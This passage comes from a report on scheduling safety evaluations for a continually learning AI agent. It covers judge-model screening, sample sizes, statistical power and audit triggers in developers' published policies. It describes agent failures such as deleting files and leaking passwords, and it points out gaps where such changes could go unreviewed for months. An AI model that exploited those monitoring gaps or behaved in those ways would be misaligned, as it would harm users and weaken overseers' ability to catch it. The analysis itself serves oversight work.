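In the weekly screen, a model judge grades every transcript, and people read 50 per behaviour. For file deletion, those would be the 20 or 30 that the judge flags and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is too small to correct any one week's score, but over a few months it can show whether the judge has started missing a lot of failures. Adding known failures to the queue would show this sooner. If the screen turns up one of the rare behaviours, the next step is to try to reproduce it.

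Each retest allows for 300 pairs of transcripts, which take about ten hours to read, so two people can settle an alarm in a day. For file deletion, the 300 pairs would come from a random half of the 600 prompts on which the lists differ. Behaviours with open-ended output could need several times as many pairs. With 16 behaviours each screened at the 5% level, a harmless update has up to a 56% chance of raising at least one false alarm, and would then have to wait a day for the retest.

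The plan is less sensitive because it uses 1,000 prompts instead of 2,000, which lowers the paired test's power to detect a 0.75-point rise in file deletions from 91% to about 68%. Screening at the 10% level would raise the power to 80%, but would add as many as 40 retests and another 480,000 trials. An alternative is to also compare each checkpoint with the original, which requires no new trials because the original's results on the same prompts are already on file. Repeating that comparison on sealed prompts for the 16 common behaviours, four times a year, would add about 160,000 trials.

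None of this would fit a developer who ships every five hours. Two million trials spread over 1,680 checkpoints and 20 behaviours come to about 60 trials per behaviour at each checkpoint. Finding no instances of a behaviour in 60 trials only shows that its rate is probably below 5%. The developer could run a small automatic test for gross breakage on every checkpoint and the full screen on one checkpoint a week.

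### What triggers a new evaluation

A developer can run a deep audit on a fixed schedule or when the model changes. Large developers' policies use several triggers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, bases the timing of risk analyses on both elapsed time and model capability. Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, such as its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, whereas it publishes a system card with each new model. The policy also calls for an extra analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models, in which case it has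 30 days to publish. The timing rules don't mention training compute.

The reference point in these rules suits a model that changes often, because small gains add up until Anthropic publishes another analysis. But the rule for public models depends only on capability. An agent that became more willing to leak passwords but no more capable wouldn't trigger it, and the change might not be covered until the next scheduled report, up to six months later.

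According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company evaluates models and safeguards during research, internal use and external release, and a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. This works well for a model that doesn't change after release, but an agent that keeps learning has no further stage to enter, so it would need some other trigger for review.

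OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) supplies a trigger based on capability, covering areas such as biological and chemical risks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes an example from August, when a few days of internal tests on an unreleased model, Astra, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The company paused some of its training and began rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A capability trigger works only if someone is already testing for the capability, so it can't replace a regular screen.

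Google DeepMind also uses capability levels. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, contains separate assessments against critical levels and tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that the tracked levels were new in September and sit below the company's red lines. A lower level is useful when assessments are months apart, because a model may cross it one or two assessments before it reaches the red line.

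The simplest schedule for the agent is a deep audit every quarter. The developer can also trigger audits when the agent's behaviour changes, which can be measured without grading by running the current checkpoint and the last audited one on the same prompts and counting how often their recorded actions differ. If their lists of deleted files differ on only 0.3% of prompts, the file-deletion rate on those prompts can't have changed by more than 0.3 percentage points, and a fuller test of that behaviour can wait. A small difference is less reassuring for password leaks. Even if the agent's relevant actions differed on only 0.1% of prompts, the leak rate could have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000. The four rare behaviours should therefore keep their quarterly audits however little the agent seems to have changed.
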